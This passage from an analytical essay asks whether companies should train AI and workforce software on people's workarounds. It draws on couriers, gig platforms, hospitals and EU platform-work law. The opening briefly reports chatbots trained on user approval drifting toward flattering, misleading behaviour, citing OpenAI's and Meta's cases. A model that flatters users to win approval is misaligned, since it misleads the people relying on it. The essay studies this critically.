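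Four of these six cases involved a trial on real orders or users. Alibaba and Cursor both reported an improvement on something other than the behaviour the system had learned from, but Cursor's was only in response time, which doesn't show that the code was any better. Alibaba's one clear success is not enough to show that using an independent measure makes success more likely. Companies also choose what to publish, and OpenAI might not have described its failure in such detail if millions of people hadn't already seen it.

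Having a measure isn't enough if the company ignores it, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts. Still, both Meta and OpenAI had some warning of the problem from a source other than user approval, which was consistently misleading.

A company could easily check some chatbot tasks independently, for example by looking up whether a booking exists or running a program to see whether it works. Relationship advice is much harder to check, since the result may take months to appear and the company may never hear about it. In Meta's trial, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where the company had the least chance of checking whether users were better off.

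## Whether workarounds should be used as training data

Any operator that retrains its software on records of what users did is probably already training on workarounds. Clerks at the housing office had filed mould under storm damage, so the office's software learned that storm repairs are slow. The office would have to find the workarounds to keep them out of the data, and finding them is also most of the work of learning from them deliberately.

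### What designers could learn

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner can gather all of it. A courier may know that a caretaker locks a certain gate at six. People can't always put such knowledge into words. A driver might always deliver to one street before another without being able to say why, and a model trained on routes could pick up a pattern that an interviewer would miss.

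Workarounds can also reveal burdens that surveys miss. A survey covers only what its designers thought to ask, and ticking "satisfied" takes a second. Someone who spends ten minutes a day getting past a screen evidently thinks it is worth the time, even if they are wrong about what the trick achieves.

If the operator ignores workarounds, users must keep doing the extra work. Suppose a parcel company hires 1,000 couriers a year, and each spends 20 hours learning which addresses cause trouble. Together they spend 20,000 hours a year learning what their colleagues already know. Leaving this knowledge to gossip also favours couriers with friends in the job, who will learn it faster.

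Of these arguments, only the one about knowledge people can't express specifically supports training a model. An operator could address the others by asking couriers what they know and putting it in a guide.

### Repair and evasion look alike

Hospital staff use workarounds to fix faulty processes, to save time, to bypass standards for some other aim, or because they don't know the correct procedure, according to *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?* A log rarely shows why someone used a workaround, so a model trained on the log would learn from all four kinds.

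Companies already misread unusual behaviour. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 Bologna court ruling against Deliveroo, whose system cut couriers' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. It also cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. The figures rest on workers' own accounts, but they suggest that an algorithm's decision to deactivate someone is a poor label for cheating.

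An operator can reduce the confusion between repairs and evasions by collecting more information before training. Suppose 600 of 1,000 departures from a planned route are repairs and 400 are evasions. The operator keeps only those where the courier finished sooner and the customer confirmed getting the parcel, which leaves 500 repairs and 50 evasions and reduces the share of evasions from 40% to 9%. This works only if evasion doesn't also improve the measure used to filter, and for something like relationship advice there may be no suitable measure.

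### Behaving for the record

People who know that software learns from them may act partly to influence it, as participants in the music-player experiment did. Couriers who knew the company was learning from their routes might take slow ones on purpose so that the software would plan easier days for them.

One courier has little reason to do this if the company trains on thousands of people, because a single person's records hardly change the model. Most of the incentive comes from personal consequences, such as a lower score or worse shifts. A company could remove much of that incentive by promising not to use the training records to rate, pay or discipline individuals, but the couriers would have to believe the promise. An organised group could still influence the model, as the simulated campaign with CVs showed.

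Frequent workarounds also mostly reflect what the most active users do. Counting each person once would correct this, but it isn't always right. Everyone should probably count equally when the records are used to learn what people want, but when they are used to learn where a van can park, a courier who goes there every day deserves more weight than one who has been twice. Neither method includes people who found the system too frustrating and left, so the operator would have to contact some of them separately.

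### Who keeps the time a trick saves

An operator may study a workaround only to block it or to get more work out of the people who invented it. Economists call a version of this problem the ratchet effect. If good results lead to a higher target, workers have a reason to hide how much they can do. The sociologist Donald Roy saw this while working in a Chicago machine shop in the 1940s, where machinists held back output because they expected management to cut the piece rate if they earned too much.

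Some drivers describe something similar today. *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking* (Zhang, 2024) reviews research on Uber's "Quests", which pay a bonus for completing a set number of trips in a set period. Drivers reported that after they finished one Quest, the next demanded longer hours for less money. Uber doesn't disclose how it chooses the offers, and each driver sees only their own, so drivers can't easily tell whether the software was responding to what they had done. *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* (Bachmann, 2025) describes how ride-hailing apps have used drivers' habits against them. Many drivers set themselves an earnings goal, and the apps have kept them on the road by reminding them how close they are to it.

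This is probably the most serious objection for paid work, because the harm can occur even if the model learns the trick perfectly. Suppose a courier on a fixed daily wage finds an order of stops that saves 30 minutes. If the software learns it and the company adds 30 minutes' worth of parcels, the courier does more work for the same pay.

Secrecy is a poor defence, however, since it protects only those who know the trick. If the company has 200 couriers and agrees to let them keep half the time saved, the inventor loses 15 minutes a day, but the 199 others gain 15 minutes each, and the company gains 50 hours of work a day. Such a deal needs an enforceable contract, because a manager who promised this informally could raise the targets a year later. It also isn't obvious that workers should keep every kind of slack. A courier who saves time by falsely reporting that customers were out is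 taking that time from people waiting for their parcels.

### Consent and payment

Few people who invent a workaround expect it to be used to train software. Chatbot users can sometimes opt out, but employees may not feel free to refuse, and European data protection authorities generally treat consent given to an employer as unreliable for that reason. Individual consent also works poorly for shared knowledge, because a company still learns a drivers' group's trick if one member agrees and the other nine refuse.

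Employers can reply that they already pay for this knowledge. If an employee finds a better way to pack a box during working hours, most people would expect the employer to be allowed to use it. This argument is weaker for drivers whom a platform treats as independent businesses, and for chatbot users, who may be paying the company. Chatbot users do get a better product if the training works, but so do the company's other customers.

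Paying everyone whose behaviour ends up in the data would often give each person very little. In 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google train on its users' posts, reportedly for about $60 million a year. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so an equal split would have given each of them about 80 cents a year. A payment into a common fund, or a say in how the company uses the data, would probably be worth more to them.

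Paying for specific information is more practical. Gojek's drivers choose whether to report a parking fee, know why the company wants the information, and get a little money in return. Payment may attract false reports, but Gojek can check whether a mall charges for parking.

### Tricks that hurt other people

A model can learn unjust norms as easily as useful ones. Yanbo Ge, Christopher Knittel and colleagues had research assistants request rides in Boston under different names. In 2016 they reported that Uber drivers cancelled on passengers with African American-sounding names more than twice as often as on those with white-sounding names. Software that learned drivers' preferences from those cancellations would find fewer rides for passengers with African American-sounding names.

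The danger is greater when officials bypass a safeguard. A tool trained on the Kentucky judges' overrides would learn to treat Black defendants more harshly, as those judges did. Other judges would then see this harsher treatment as the advice of a neutral system.

If a departure mainly affects someone other than the person who made it, an operator could leave it out of the training data until somebody has checked what happened to the people affected, with the help of those people or their representatives. This is better than excluding all such departures permanently, which would rule out the Kentucky overrides but also the decisions of the child-neglect hotline staff in Pennsylvania, who reduced a racial disparity. Checking is slow, and sometimes the outcome can't be observed, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

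### Other ways to use the knowledge

An operator can treat a workaround as a report to investigate. Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, examined twelve workarounds at a Dutch hospital. They recorded each one's motive, its effects on other work and the possible responses. The hospital then chose how to respond, and some of its decisions led directly to improvements. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, and the researchers were testing their own method. Hospitals in Pennsylvania can also describe workarounds, including those that kept a patient from harm, through the state's incident-reporting system, as the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory suggests. Investigating every case is more practical for a few dozen recurring tricks than for millions of rephrased prompts, but an operator could investigate a sample of the prompts.

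Negotiation makes more sense when users understand the system well enough but want something different from it. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran an experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works councils, which represent employees, discussed a simulated management system and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality. Nobody worked under the design, so the experiment shows that agreement is possible but not that the design would deliver both benefits.

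Consultation often leaves out the people who invent the workarounds. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of surveyed firms claimed to consult workers but mostly meant managers. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that unions should bargain over its design.

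Appeals and official overrides let people explain why the software is wrong, which a workaround can't do. The Texas survey suggests that appeals can uncover many mistakes. They also give the operator a stated reason and a decision by someone who looked into the case, which are better training data than an unexplained refusal. But people who distrust the company or can't wait may never appeal, so a low number of appeals isn't evidence that the system works well.

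Workers can also collect the data themselves. In 2020 Willy Solis, who shopped and delivered for the American company Shipt, and Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT, gathered screenshots of pay from more than 200 workers. About 40% of them were earning at least 10% less than they would have under Shipt's previous pay formula. In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from the company. Most of them earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Volunteers may differ from other workers, since people with a grievance have more reason to join such projects. Still, workers who pool their records can test suspicions that none of them could test alone, and Zhang argues that policymakers need this kind of evidence because interviews rarely connect a harm to the feature that caused it.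 Workers who hold the data could also set terms for its use in training.

Chatbots affect too many people for everyone to negotiate, but a sample of the public can help set the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. A model trained on the most widely supported rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well at language and maths. Designers can't use general rules like these to identify useful workarounds, but the rules could help them decide which workarounds a model shouldn't learn from. The company still decides whom to ask and how to turn the answers into training.

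### What European law requires

The most detailed law on these matters is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its main rules on algorithms are as follows:

- Platforms may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations, including those with other workers, or to collect their personal data when they aren't working or offering to work.
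- They must tell workers which main factors a system uses and how much each one matters, including how workers' own behaviour influences its decisions.
- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing a system or substantially changing its use. One with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay reasonable costs for an expert to advise them.
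- Workers can have their data, including ratings, sent directly to someone else. Platforms must also give them a private way to contact each other, and may not monitor it.

The Directive doesn't say whether a platform may train on workarounds, and it doesn't require payment for them. A platform can't use automated monitoring to search drivers' private chats for tricks, but the rules don't forbid it from studying the orders drivers refuse on duty. An open group with 28,000 members, like the one Gojek drivers use, might not count as private. The right to consultation may also offer little protection against gradual change. If a company retrains every month, each update on its own may not count as substantial, even if a year of updates transforms the job.

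Self-employed workers get most of the Directive's protections on data, explanations and human decisions, but only employees' representatives have the right to be consulted. Employment status therefore matters. Under the Directive, when the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the Directive, and Cyprus and Malta already had laws giving platform workers employment status. France had said it would be late. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.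 Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, although under its own terms, the Directive does not justify this.

The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce it in court against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers.

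Older data protection law applies in the meantime. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million for this and for not informing drivers properly. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

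The Directive doesn't protect staff in an Amazon warehouse or an office with a query quota, because they don't work through a platform. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can obey data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. The European Commission is planning a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, which could extend some of the Directive's protections to ordinary employment.

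### Matching the response to the workaround

Training is the best response to only a few kinds of workaround. The table applies once an investigator has tested why people use the workaround.

| Workaround | Response | Reason | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering stops to suit parking and locked gates | Train, and check the results on real deliveries | The knowledge is local, and couriers can't always explain it | The company may turn the time saved into more parcels |
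| Entering a false code because no option fits | Redesign the form | This is cheap, and makes later records accurate | Staff may choose "unknown" even when they know the cause |
| Padding queries to meet a quota | Redesign the target | Padding contains no knowledge about the work | Some people may stop using a tool that would have helped them |
| Refusing badly paid orders | Negotiate | Workers and company want different things, which more data can't settle | Customers and unorganised workers have no seat at the table |
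| Placing fake orders to gain credit | Enforce, with a human decision and an appeal | Other drivers lose, and even most drivers object | Detection software may punish innocent people |
| Overriding a safeguard that protects someone else | Enforce by default, and review the stated reasons | The person taking the risk isn't the one who bears it | The safeguard itself may be wrong |
| Arranging shift swaps in a private chat | Leave alone | It gives workers some flexibility at little cost | Workers outside the chat get fewer chances |
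| Adding "please" to a prompt | Leave alone | It is harmless, and says little about the answer's quality | Users may blame their wording for faults they should report |
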